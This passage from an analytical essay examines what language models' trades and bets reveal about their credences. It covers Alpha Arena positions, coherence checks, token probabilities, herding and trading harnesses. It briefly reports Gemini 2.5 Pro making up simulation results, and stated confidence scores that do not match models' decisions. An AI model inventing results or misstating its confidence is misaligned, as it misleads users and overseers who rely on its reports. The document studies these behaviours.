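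Pooling bets on different events does not reveal what share of Kelly a model uses, even if that share is assumed to be constant, because each bet adds an unknown credence along with an equation, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations. Outcomes can settle the share only with a further assumption. If events on which a model stakes 10% at 60 cents happen 76% of the time, the model looks well calibrated under quarter Kelly, which implies a credence of 76%, and underconfident under full Kelly, which implies 64%. An observer who picks quarter Kelly for that reason has assumed that the model is calibrated, and can no longer use the same bets to test whether it is.

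## Whether stated confidence, orders and portfolios agree

An observer can check whether a model's credences are consistent with each other before any event settles, though consistent credences can still be wrong. The confidence a model reports should agree with the bet it places, its positions in related contracts should not guarantee a loss, and its credences should change sensibly as news arrives. A failure means that at least one part of the record is a poor guide to the model's credences, but it doesn't prove that the model has none, since people fail these checks too.

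### Claude's bitcoin trade

Claude Sonnet 4.5's purchase of 0.62 bitcoin in Alpha Arena is the best-documented trade for comparing a bet with a stated confidence. The order filled at $108,026. Claude stood to gain $2,974 per bitcoin if the price reached its target of $111,000, and to lose $1,665 if the price fell to its exit level of $106,361. If it held until one or the other happened, it would break even, before fees, with a credence of

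1,665 ÷ (1,665 + 2,974) = 0.36

that the target would come first. For a full-Kelly bettor, the $997 that Claude put at risk, from an account of $10,259, implies a credence of 0.42. (Both figures are about 0.01 higher than at the price in Claude's prompt, which was slightly below the price it paid.) Claude reported a confidence of 0.72.

The order is consistent with the score. Any credence above 0.36 would have justified buying, and a cautious bettor with a credence of 0.72 could have chosen the same stake. But if 0.72 was Claude's credence that bitcoin would reach the target first, Claude expected an average profit of about $1,040, a tenth of its account, from a price pattern that every other trader could see. A model may be that overconfident, or the score may not have been a probability, since Nof1 never tied it to an event.

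Nof1's published log shows that Claude held two other positions during the trade, in the cryptocurrencies ether and XRP. The same calculation gives their break-even probabilities.

| Position | Leverage | Amount at risk | Break-even probability | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 20 | $997 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Ether | 15 | $358 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| XRP | 8 | $595 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

Across the three positions, leverage rises with confidence but the amount at risk does not. One might expect the rise in leverage, since the prompt tied position size to the confidence score. Three positions would fall into any given order by chance one time in six, so neither pattern is strong evidence.

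The gap between the last two columns is more informative. All six models in that season made money on only 25 to 30% of their trades. If Claude's scores were usually between 0.6 and 0.75 and meant the chance of a profitable trade, they were far too high. Claude's win rate looks closer to the break-even column, which is roughly the win rate a trader with no edge would have with these exit levels. The comparison is rough because the models could close positions early and the three scores may not be typical of Claude's 38 trades.

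Qwen3-Max's confidence scores were consistently the highest and GPT-5's the lowest, but Nof1 saw no apparent link between the scores and how well the models traded. Qwen3-Max did finish the season first and GPT-5 last, though a single season can't establish a connection. A model that gives all its trades high scores could still rank them correctly. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the results of each model's more confident trades with those of its less confident ones.

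The format of Claude's reply gives another reason for doubt. In the published version, the confidence score comes after the leverage, quantity, exit levels and justification. Language models write in sequence, so if Claude wrote the reply in this order, it had already committed to the trade when it produced the score of 0.72. Claude also didn't mention a confidence score in its earlier reasoning about the trade's size. The score may therefore describe a trade it had already decided on, although Nof1's prompt told the models to use the score to size their positions.

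Even when a prompt calls a confidence score a probability, the score is hard to check unless the prompt says what event it refers to. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked GPT-4o to rank ten stocks by their returns in the following week and to report its confidence as "a probability that ranges from 0 to 1". Ten stocks can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so hardly any forecaster could honestly give even a 1% probability that the whole ranking was right, and the prompt didn't name another event. In a separate test, the researchers defined the event by asking for a low and a high forecast that should have an 80% chance of containing a stock's return. The return fell inside GPT-4o's range about 69% of the time, so the model was overconfident. Ranges taken directly from the historical data contained the return 78% of the time.

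### Asking for a probability and a bet

Several experiments have directly compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs, and concluded that their actions can be inconsistent with those beliefs. Direction is a crude test, because a model that gives an event a 40% chance should still bet on it if a contract paying $1 costs 30 cents.

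Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used a more demanding test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. For each case, they asked 16 separate questions, three about how likely the event was and 13 that called for a decision.

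Most of the decisions came in matched sets. One prompt offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. Another instructed the model to act if the probability was above one third, and a third stated that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. Someone who cares only about the average result should act in all three versions if she thinks the probability is above one third, and in none if she thinks it is below.

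Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number per case that would account for all the answers. For the strongest models, a number inferred from one group of answers predicted the others well, ordering pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. A single stated probability provided more than 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form, which could reflect risk aversion. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

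These results are the best evidence so far that a capable model's stated confidence and its bets can express the same credence. But they come from simple yes-or-no choices with stated payoffs. A trading agent also has to find the event, allow for fees and decide how much to stake, and the study doesn't show that the agreement holds when those steps are added.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for information that a model uses in its decisions but leaves out of its stated probability. For example, a model might give many patients the same 30% chance of having a disease but decide to treat only some of them. If the patients it treats turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions contain information that its stated probability does not. The study found such gaps in medical tasks, though the gaps were small for the strongest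 models. The method needs no assumption about the model's preferences, which makes it attractive for trading records. A researcher could compare contracts with the same price and stated probability, and check whether the model won more often where it had staked more.

To compare a model's stated probabilities with its trades, a researcher has to decide when to ask for the probability. If the model states a number just before it trades, the number may influence the order. If it states the number in a separate session, it may have reasoned to a different view. Smolin and Wilder measured this second problem in two models. They had each model reason about a case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning it had followed. Their method also suggests a solution,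 which is to save the reasoning that led up to a trade and continue it in two separate copies, asking one for an order and the other for a probability.

Comparing stated confidence with stakes is pointless for systems such as the Olas bots and the agent in *Beyond Forecasting*, where code calculates the stake from the model's probability. The World Cup contest run by Ding and colleagues is more useful because the models gave forecasts and chose their own stakes.

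### Portfolios that are certain to lose

An agent's credences in different events also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose three contracts each pay $1 if tomorrow's highest temperature in New York falls within a certain range, and the ranges don't overlap. An agent that buys one of each, for 40, 35 and 35 cents, spends $1.10 and gets back at most $1. It is certain to lose at least ten cents, and it loses the whole $1.10 if the temperature falls outside all three ranges.

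If the agent placed the three orders together, wanted only money and planned to hold the contracts until settlement, its credences in the three ranges were above 0.40, 0.35 and 0.35. These credences add up to more than 1.10, so the agent made a Dutch book against itself. If the "no" contracts cost 60, 65 and 65 cents, another trader could buy all three for $1.90 and be guaranteed at least $2.

*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) gives the general rule for *n* outcomes of which exactly one must occur. One "yes" contract on every outcome pays $1 in total, and one "no" contract on every outcome pays *n* − 1 dollars. If the price of either set plus trading costs is less than its payout, buying the set guarantees a profit.

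An observer can check whether a larger portfolio is certain to lose money by listing every possible combination of outcomes and seeing whether the agent makes a net loss in all of them. This is easier than the calculation Andrews and Sarkar used to test models' forecasts. They had to search for the bets that would exploit a model most, whereas a trading agent has already chosen its bets.

A certain loss doesn't always mean that the agent's credences were incoherent. It may have bought the three contracts on different days, with credences that were coherent each day but changed with the weather forecast. The later purchases may even have been the best decision available. Suppose that the three ranges cover every possible temperature, and that the agent bought the first contract for 40 cents but now thinks that range unlikely. Selling the contract at the highest bid, 20 cents, would lose 20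 cents. Buying the other two for 70 cents guarantees a payout of one dollar, so the agent loses only 10 cents overall. A check of the final portfolio alone would count this sensible decision as a mistake.

The fairest test would use only new positions that an agent opened at the same time, with the same information. Even then, some failures would come from poor arithmetic rather than incoherent credences. In three runs reported in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, models kept a correct record of their wins and losses but placed bets that added up to about 0.2% more than they had.

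Passing the test is weak evidence of coherence. An agent with credences of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.45 in the three ranges might buy only the first contract because it was short of cash, and its portfolio would not show that its credences add up to more than 1.

No published study appears to have checked the live portfolios of language models for coherence. Prediction Arena would be a natural place to start, because most of its settled positions were in weather contracts and the researchers saved the reasoning from every cycle. The nearest work on real trades concerns prediction markets as a whole. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that traders made $1.12 million from sets of contracts whose prices did not fit together. They made only about $32,000 of this by buying a complete set and waiting for settlement, and the rest through a conversion mechanism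 that let them collect the profit sooner. But many traders together set those prices, so the prices can be incoherent even if every trader is coherent.

### Consistency checks on forecasts

Researchers have tested models' forecasts for coherence much more thoroughly than models' portfolios. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) generated sets of related questions about future events and asked a model each question separately. They used ten checks, including that the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and that an event should not be more likely than anything it implies. Another check, on conditional probabilities, is that the chance that a candidate wins the nomination, multiplied by the chance that she wins the election if nominated, should equal the chance that she does both.

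They scored each check by the profit a trader could guarantee if the model's probabilities were prices in a market with Hanson's logarithmic rule. A model failed a check if this profit was at least 0.01 on their scale, which is roughly what it would be if the model gave an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

Models that were more consistent also tended to forecast more accurately, as measured by the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities). On some checks, including the conditional one, the correlation was above 0.9. Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove opportunities for guaranteed profit. It became more consistent on the checks used to adjust it, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate, which suggests that inconsistency is more a sign of weak forecasting than a cause of it.

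Andrews and Sarkar found the same connection in newer models. Their measure of incoherence can be read as the smallest change that would make a set of probabilities coherent, where the size of a change is the distance moved by the probability that moves furthest. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.002 on average in the basic test, so adjustments of about 0.2 percentage points were enough. Mistral Small 3.2 scored 0.20, so at least one probability typically had to move by 20 points. The 15 models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence.

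A trading record would not show the smaller of these errors, though it could easily show an error of 20 points. For the three temperature contracts, an error of 0.2 points in each credence could cost an agent at most 0.6 cents in total. The spread on a single contract in Prediction Arena was often two to five cents, so the agent would rarely have a reason to place the losing combination of orders.

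The incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B came more from the wording and context of the question than from randomness. The model gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time. Incoherence increased when Andrews and Sarkar added a news headline about the company, told the model to follow a particular forecasting procedure, or had the person asking mention that about 10% of her savings was in the stock. Trading prompts contain a lot of this kind of material. The incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers put all 14 questions about a stock's next-day return in one prompt.

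*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar difference with questions about politics, technology and other news. When the models answered related questions in separate chats, they usually broke the probability rules in more than half of the test scenarios. When they answered the questions in a single chat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one out of 30.

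An agent that sees all three temperature contracts in one prompt may therefore choose a coherent set of bets, while the same model might not if its software showed it one contract at a time. In the second case, it isn't clear that the model has a single set of credences for the portfolio to reflect, because each answer may express a credence formed only in that conversation.

### Confidence that never changed

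Credences should also change with the evidence. In the last prompt before Claude's bitcoin position closed, the price had risen to $110,857.50, only $142.50 short of the target. If a price has no tendency to drift up or down, its chance of reaching the target before the exit level is its distance from the exit level divided by the distance between the two:

(110,857.50 − 106,361) ÷ (111,000 − 106,361) = 0.97.

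When Claude bought, the same calculation gave 0.36. Its reported confidence was still 0.72.

Claude's stated confidence of 0.72 may have been its credence in reaching the target at the start. If it still was, Claude should have closed the position, and its decision to hold contradicted its stated confidence. By holding, it stood to gain another $88 at the target or give up $2,788 if the price fell to the exit level. At a credence of 0.72, the expected loss from holding was about $717.

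A simpler explanation is that Claude copied the number. Each prompt listed Claude's open positions with the confidence score it had given when it opened them. Claude's reply repeated the 0.72, along with the original exit levels and $997 at risk, and left the justification blank. Claude wrote in its reasoning that the price was very close to the target and decided to let the position close automatically, which shows that it had noticed the change. The reasoning is therefore better evidence of Claude's view at that point than the score.

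The XRP score also stayed at 0.62 in both published prompts, while the chance of reaching the target, assuming no drift, rose from 0.46 to 0.57. Holding the position was consistent with the score here. But because the software stores the score and shows it back to the model, repeated prompts can't be used to measure how the model's credence changed. To do so, Nof1 would have had to remove the old score from the prompt and ask the model for a new probability of a defined event.

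Fresh probabilities would allow a proper test of coherence over time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) defines this as agreement between a current prediction and the average prediction the forecaster expects to make after learning more. Suppose a trader has a credence of 0.72 that a contract will pay. She expects a report tomorrow to move it to either 0.90 or 0.40, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is 0.65, not 0.72, so her credences are incoherent.

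A bookmaker can exploit the difference. He sells the trader the contract today for 72 cents and buys it back tomorrow, for 90 cents if the report is favourable or 40 cents if it is not. He also bets her 25 cents at even odds that the report will be favourable, which she considers fair. He makes 72 − 90 + 25 = 7 cents if the report is favourable and 72 − 40 − 25 = 7 cents if it is not, so she loses 7 cents either way, before anyone knows whether the contract pays.

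One large change of mind doesn't prove that a trader is incoherent, since a coherent trader will sometimes learn something surprising. But a coherent trader can't expect her credence to move in a particular direction. A researcher could test whether a model meets this standard by collecting many series of its stated probabilities and checking whether something it already knew, such as having just bought the contract, predicted the next change. Reason and colleagues tested statistical prediction models rather than trading agents, and they stress that a model can be incoherent in this way and still be accurate.

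Filbry and colleagues tested whether language models can update correctly when given all the information they need. They invented families of proteins, gave each model the starting probabilities and the exact chance of every experimental result, and asked it to identify a protein from a series of experiments. Models that answered immediately updated badly, but those that could reason first came close to the correct probabilities in the simpler version of the task. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the simulation's results until the researchers let it run code, and then did well.

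A trader has a harder job because nobody supplies the exact chance of seeing a particular price movement if bitcoin is about to rise. The Alpha Arena models also couldn't run code and had no record of their earlier reasoning. Nof1 found that they sometimes misunderstood their own plans. GPT-5 wrote an exit condition involving an "EMA20 reclaim" (the price climbing back above a moving average) and later wasn't sure how to apply it. In a test run, a smaller Qwen model set a target for a 0.5% gain at the wrong price, later noticed the error, and hesitated instead of taking its profit. When a model changes its position after such a mix-up, its view of where the market is going may not have changed.

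### Token probabilities and declared confidence

Researchers can sometimes measure a model's confidence from the probability it gave to each possible token (a word or piece of a word) before choosing one. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, asked GPT-4o whether news about a company was good or bad for its share price. They compared the confidence the model stated when asked with its "inner confidence", which they measured by how far the probability of its answer was from one half.

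Inner confidence helped identify the better predictions. In a sample of 100,000 news items, the model was right about 65% of the time in the fifth of cases where its inner confidence was highest, and 51% in the fifth where it was lowest. The researchers also tested a strategy that bought shares after good overnight news and bet against shares after bad news. Its Sharpe ratio was 4.24 when it used every prediction and 5.15 when it used only those with high inner confidence. Predictions with low inner confidence produced no reliable profit. Selecting predictions by declared confidence did not raise the average return, and it lowered the Sharpe ratio.

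GPT-4o declared a confidence of exactly 0.8 in more than 35% of cases. Its declared confidence also depended on which answer it had just written. The researchers took 500 news items on which the model was nearly undecided and ran each one 100 times, so that by chance it sometimes chose "A", for good news, and sometimes "B", for bad. For the same item, its declared confidence was about 0.03 higher after "A" than after "B", even when the token probabilities slightly favoured "B". The score was therefore partly a reaction to the answer already written, and the same may be true of a confidence score written after a trade.

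Token probabilities can't be read directly as credences. GPT-4o's were mostly close to 0 or 1, but its most confident fifth of predictions were right less than two thirds of the time. The probabilities were useful for ranking predictions, but a trader who put them into the Kelly formula would have bet far too much. The researchers' rules chose the trades, so the study shows that the probabilities contained useful information, but not that GPT-4o would have used it if trading for itself.

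The method may also work less well for models that reason at length before they act. By the time such a model writes "buy", its reasoning may have made that word almost certain, even if it considered doubts along the way. Running the reasoning several times and counting how often the model decides to buy would reveal some of that uncertainty, but would require many more model calls per trade.

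## Copying the market and one another

Suppose two agents each buy a contract on an interest-rate cut at 60 cents. If they decided separately, the second purchase adds to the evidence that a cut is more than 60% likely. It adds less if one agent followed the other, or if both started from the market price, read the same news, or learned the same habits in training.

These possibilities affect the inference from position to credence differently. An agent that adopts the market price may believe it, even though other people worked it out. An agent that follows a rival may think the rival knows something, or may only want to keep up, as in the Alpha Arena mode that showed models their ranks. Agents with the same news may each have a credence based on evidence, but treating their positions as independent counts that evidence twice. Models with similar training may misread different evidence in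 the same way.

### Four models and the bookmakers' odds

Ding and colleagues ran a World Cup contest that shows how close models can stay to a market. Four models forecast 104 matches and placed virtual bets. About 24 hours before each match, the models searched the web and gave probabilities for a win by either team or a draw. The researchers also converted bookmakers' odds for every match into probabilities by removing the bookmaker's margin.

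Besides agreeing on the most likely result in 92% of matches, the models gave the first-listed team probabilities that had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. None had a better Brier score than the market, though Claude and Grok came within 0.002 of it. (These scores add up the squared errors for three possible results, so they are higher than scores for yes-or-no questions.)

| Forecaster | Brier score | Return on money staked | Bets against the market's favourite | Return on those bets |
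|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | −18.1% | 58% | −24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | +8.0% | 36% | −14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | +3.7% | 14% | −12% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | +10.3% | 5% | +33% |
| Betting market | 0.4688 | – | – | – |

Grok's 33% comes from only five bets. Its overall return is also less impressive than it looks, because favourites won more often in this tournament than their odds implied. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made about 10%.

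Ding and colleagues describe the models as roughly restating the same price, and the models may have copied the odds. Claude mentioned the betting market in all of its forecasts, GPT-5.5 in 92% and Gemini in only 12%, but Gemini's probabilities still followed the market's closely. Gemini may have read the odds without saying so, or read match previews by journalists who had seen them. It may also have judged the teams on form and squad strength, as bookmakers do, and reached similar numbers. We can't tell from the contest which explanation is right, because no model forecast with the odds hidden.

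A model that fully adopted the market's probabilities would have no reason to bet, since it would expect to lose the bookmaker's margin, about 5% of each stake. Grok nevertheless bet on all 104 matches, nearly always on the favourite. Either it estimated a small edge in almost every match, or it backed the most likely winner without comparing its own probability with the odds. The second explanation is more likely, because its stakes depended much more on its confidence than on its edge. Claude mentioned the odds every time but bet against the favourite in more than half its bets, so a model can mention the odds without deferring to them.

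### Borrowed credences

Someone who reads a forecast of a 70% chance of rain and takes an umbrella believes rain is likely, even though she has done no meteorology. By the same reasoning, a model that adopts a market price can have a real credence, since on the functionalist view it doesn't matter where the number came from.

Deferring to the market is often sensible too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, describes an earlier test in which the best language model had the market price in its prompt. The model's Brier score was 0.109 and the price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating the price. The newer system was also given the price and scored 0.075, so it improved on the price.

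The case against counting probabilities copied from a market as a model's beliefs depends on what the observer wants to know. If the observer wants to know what the model can work out about the world, a copied probability is evidence about the market's traders. It is also weak evidence of what the model would believe where no market exists. For this reason, *AIA Forecaster* warns that access to prices can hide differences in forecasting skill.

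A model's forecast can also differ from the market price without evidence against that price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasts on live prediction markets, found that most models stayed close to the market when its data was in their prompts. But some rarely gave probabilities as extreme as the market's when prices were near 0 or 100 cents. If such a model gives a probability of 0.92 when a contract costs 97 cents, its forecast makes the contract look overpriced and would lead to a bet on "no". But the gap may only reflect a tendency to avoid extreme probabilities.

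### Hiding or changing the price

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting agent with and without the market price in its prompt and found that including the price substantially improved forecasts on market questions. With the price, the agent scored 83.8 on an index where 100 is perfect, compared with 81.5 for using the price alone as the forecast. On 200 questions, that difference could be due to chance. Two competing systems that also saw the price scored slightly lower than the price alone, but those differences could be due to chance too.

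Hiding the price is harder when a model can search the web. The AIA researchers blocked the largest prediction-market sites from the search results, but a news article might still quote the odds.

Showing models the same number can make their forecasts differ more. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), models forecast companies' earnings per share from official filings, either directly or by starting from the average forecast of professional analysts. Starting from the average put 59.5% of the models' forecasts inside the analysts' range, up from 41.1%, but made the forecasts less accurate. It also increased the differences between models, which adjusted the average by different amounts. The models' average positions among the analysts' forecasts ran from the 37th to the 49th percentile when they forecast directly, and from the 30th to the 75th when they started from the analysts'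 average.

Researchers can also ask for a probability before revealing the price. In Olson (2014), *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring*, human forecasters had to give estimates before they could see the market's history. The worry was anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. Olson points out that a market price may contain information, so moving towards it need not be a mistake. With a language model, researchers could ask separate copies for a probability, showing the price to some and not to others.

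A false price would allow a more exact measurement. Suppose a model always gets the same saved news about an event, with no web access, and researchers change only the displayed price. If the model says 0.49 when the price is 0.40 and 0.79 when it is 0.80, its answer has risen by 0.30 for a price rise of 0.40. If it mixes its own estimate with the price in fixed proportions, the price has a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Its own estimate is then

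(0.49 − 0.75 × 0.40) ÷ 0.25 = 0.76.

This experiment would distinguish deference to the price from caution, which is impossible from the size of a bet alone. A large weight on the price wouldn't show that the model had reasoned badly, since it had no information that the price was false. No one seems to have published this experiment with trading agents.

Another approach leaves the price visible and measures what the agent adds to it. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) subtracts an agent's Brier score from the market's. If the price is 0.60, the agent forecasts 0.80 and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that repeats the price always scores zero.

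Even when an agent improves substantially on the market price, the improvement takes many forecasts to detect. If an event's true probability is 0.70 and the price is 0.60, an agent that correctly says 0.70 gains only 0.01 per forecast on average. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that researchers need about 350 settled forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.02, and about four times as many for a gain of 0.01. An agent could therefore be ten percentage points more accurate than the price on every contract and still appear to be copying the market after several hundred forecasts.

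### Following other traders

Copying a rival can also be rational. Suppose an asset is worth either $100 or nothing, with even chances, and its price is fixed at $50. Each trader has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders get good clues and buy. A third trader who sees both purchases and assumes the buyers acted on their clues should put the odds of the high value at 7 × 7 to 3 × 3, or 49 to 9, before considering her own clue. A bad clue lowers the odds to 7 to 3, a probability of 0.70, and a good clue raises the probability to 0.93. She buys in either case, so her purchase doesn't show which clue she got.

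This trader's purchase correctly shows that her credence is above 0.5, but not what her clue was. Every later trader is in the same position and will buy too, which economists call an information cascade. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that its mathematical model of language model agents ends in a cascade once the shared belief is strong enough.

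A price that responds to trading can prevent this. If the first two purchases had raised the price to $84.48, the value they imply, the third trader would have bought on a good clue and sold on a bad one, so others could still have inferred her clue from her trade.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the Federal Reserve system, tested four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, in markets of this kind. They repeated an experiment previously run on 32 finance professionals. When the price fully reflected past trades, the models bought on good clues and sold on bad ones in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, the price responded too slowly, so following the crowd was sometimes the best strategy. The models followed their own clues in 97% of those decisions and never followed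 the crowd, though in theory they should have done so more than a third of the time.

This was more a mistake than a sign of independent judgement. In nearly two thirds of the written explanations, the models worked out the asset's value from their private clue alone. One agent with a bad clue bought at 15.52, reasoning that a 30% chance of 100 is worth 30. That low price already reflected other traders' bad clues, and an agent that took the price into account would have valued the asset at about 7.

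Instructions changed this behaviour. After Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd was optimal, the models followed it in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version; in theory, this was optimal in 82%. The models' average payoff in that version rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

Language models do follow the crowd in other settings. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked agents to act as listeners who chose songs by title, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend them. Some agents could see how many recommendations each of the 48 songs had already received. In all 13 models tested, seeing these counts shifted recommendations away from those the agents made independently. When the songs were in random order, the shift was about nine times as large as in a similar human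 experiment, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed. The first 30 agents' choices usually predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who couldn't see the counts did. Models that scored higher on general ability tests were less influenced by the counts.

The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ. Hansen and Lee gave each agent a clue with a stated accuracy and a clear way to calculate a payoff, while the other study used songs, for which there is no correct choice. A memecoin trader also has no clue with a stated accuracy, and much of the information available is the token's recent popularity.

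Agents in the live vaults run by Barton and colleagues herded on a large scale. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents could not communicate, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that later agents saw. Over the 21 days, the researchers counted 3,878 times when at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes.

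The 1,544 purchases are not all separate judgements that FEET would rise, because some agents may have reacted to earlier purchases, while others may have responded to the same prompt in the same way and would have bought without seeing those purchases. Barton and colleagues do not distinguish between these causes. Because they saved the prompts, they could replay them without the earlier FEET purchases in the market data and count how many agents still bought.

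Contests can prevent direct copying by hiding rivals' answers. In Foresight Arena, agents submit a coded version of their forecasts and reveal the numbers only after the deadline. Their forecasts can still match because the agents have read the same price or news.

### Shared data and shared training

Models given the same inputs can take different positions. In Alpha Arena, all six models received the same kind of prompt and market data, but Nof1 found that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro bet on falling prices much more often than the others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did. Agents running the same model can also trade in opposite directions. In the vaults on Base, 92.9% of trades occurred in five-minute periods when some agents bought a token and others sold it, because their owners' instructions and existing holdings differed.

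False information can push many agents to trade the same way. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market where agents could see an asset's true value. They then gave every agent eight comments that called this value 25 to 30% too high and told it to trade on a lower figure. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash did so, 54% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. An observer who saw only the selling could easily and wrongly conclude that many agents had independently judged the asset overpriced.

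Training can produce agreement that has even less to do with the market. Barton and colleagues describe a separate test in which their group swapped token names while using real market statistics. Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen models showed similar preferences between names. They bought tokens named after animals more often, even when their explanations referred only to market data. If four models buy such a token, their agreement may reflect a shared preference for its name.

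Models often share mistakes outside finance as well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so replacing weak models with strong ones may not make errors more independent.

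Ross and colleagues measured how much this limits the value of asking more models. They gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and true value. If what remains has variance σ² for a single model and an average correlation of ρ between models, the variance of the average across *N* models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second does not. In Ross and colleagues' data, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. Averaging seven such models reduces the variance only to about 0.012. Adding more could never bring it below 0.010, which is about what averaging two independent models would achieve. Correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference, so choosing models from different companies may not help much. Their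 measure is not purely error, though, because it can include sensible reactions to momentum or analysts' opinions.

Shared mistakes about future events are harder to interpret, because forecasters can all be wrong through bad luck. GPT-5.5 picked the wrong result in 33 World Cup matches, and the four models disagreed in only eight, so all four must have been wrong in at least 25. If their mistakes had been independent, all four would have been wrong in about one match. But even four perfect forecasters would all back a team with a 60% chance of winning, and all four would be wrong 40% of the time. A better test would compare how the models' probabilities differ from the market's. If several models give a team a chance of winning ten percentage points above the market's, and those gaps don't predict results, the models probably share an error.

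The models' forecasts still contain some independent information. *TimeSeek* (2026), which compared forecasting agents with prediction markets, found that the size of a model's errors correlated at only 0.19 to 0.41 with the size of the market's. Combining Claude's forecasts with those of Kimi K2.5 reduced Claude's shortfall on a standard skill score by 40%, so Kimi's forecasts contained information that Claude's lacked.

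## How prompts, tools and trading rules shape the positions

Two agents with the same credence can take different positions because the software around each model controls what it reads and what happens to its answer. The record of a single bet gives a rough idea of how many steps separate the credence from the position.

### One bet from scan to order

*Beyond Forecasting* describes Raven-Agent, a system that bets real money on Polymarket. On 20 March 2026, its software fetched 1,544 markets, dropped all but 92 for reasons such as poor liquidity, and picked 12 for closer analysis. It recommended three bets, one of them that crude oil would not settle at $100 a barrel by the end of the month. Raven-Agent never analysed the markets it dropped, so an observer can't conclude that it agreed with their prices.

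The "no" contract on oil cost 34.6 cents, which implied a 65.4% probability of "yes". Raven-Agent started from that probability and adjusted it. It subtracted 20 percentage points because the contract depended on official settlement prices, not brief spikes during the day, 17 because notes on the market's page mentioned oil only above $70, and 10 because little time remained. It took off another 0.4 for users' comments, which were mostly jokes. That left 18% for "yes" and 82% for "no". Raven-Agent didn't cite that day's oil price in any of these steps, so a current quote might have led the same model to a very different number.

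Ordinary code then took over. It ranks possible bets by their expected return per 30 days,

(*p*/*q* − 1) × 30/*T*,

where *p* is the agent's probability, *q* is the price and *T* is the number of days until settlement. Suppose two contracts each cost 50 cents. One has a probability of 0.55 and settles in five days, so it scores 0.60. The other has a probability of 0.70 but settles in 100 days, so it scores only 0.12. Raven-Agent would prefer the contract on which it disagrees less with the market.

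The code sized the oil bet at a quarter of the Kelly fraction, or 18.1% of the bankroll. Before placing an order, the code also checks it against limits on the size of one trade, the total amount at risk and the amount bet on one event. Later, it closes any position whose loss exceeds a set share of its cost. If the "no" contract fell to 15 cents, this rule might sell it while the agent's estimate was still 82%, even though the lower price made the contract a better bet by that estimate. Such a sale would not be evidence that the agent had changed its estimate.

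Other harnesses leave more of these decisions to the model, but they all have some of the same layers.

| Layer | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Data format | What the model thinks has happened in the market |
| Prompt | The model's goal, its caution and how often it trades |
| Memory | Which earlier decisions and results influence the next one |
| Tools | The evidence behind the credence |
| Market menu | Which credences can lead to a bet at all |
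| Sizing rule | How much money the system bets for a given credence |
| Caps | The largest bet, and which orders the software rejects |
| Exit rules | When a position closes, whatever the model then thinks |

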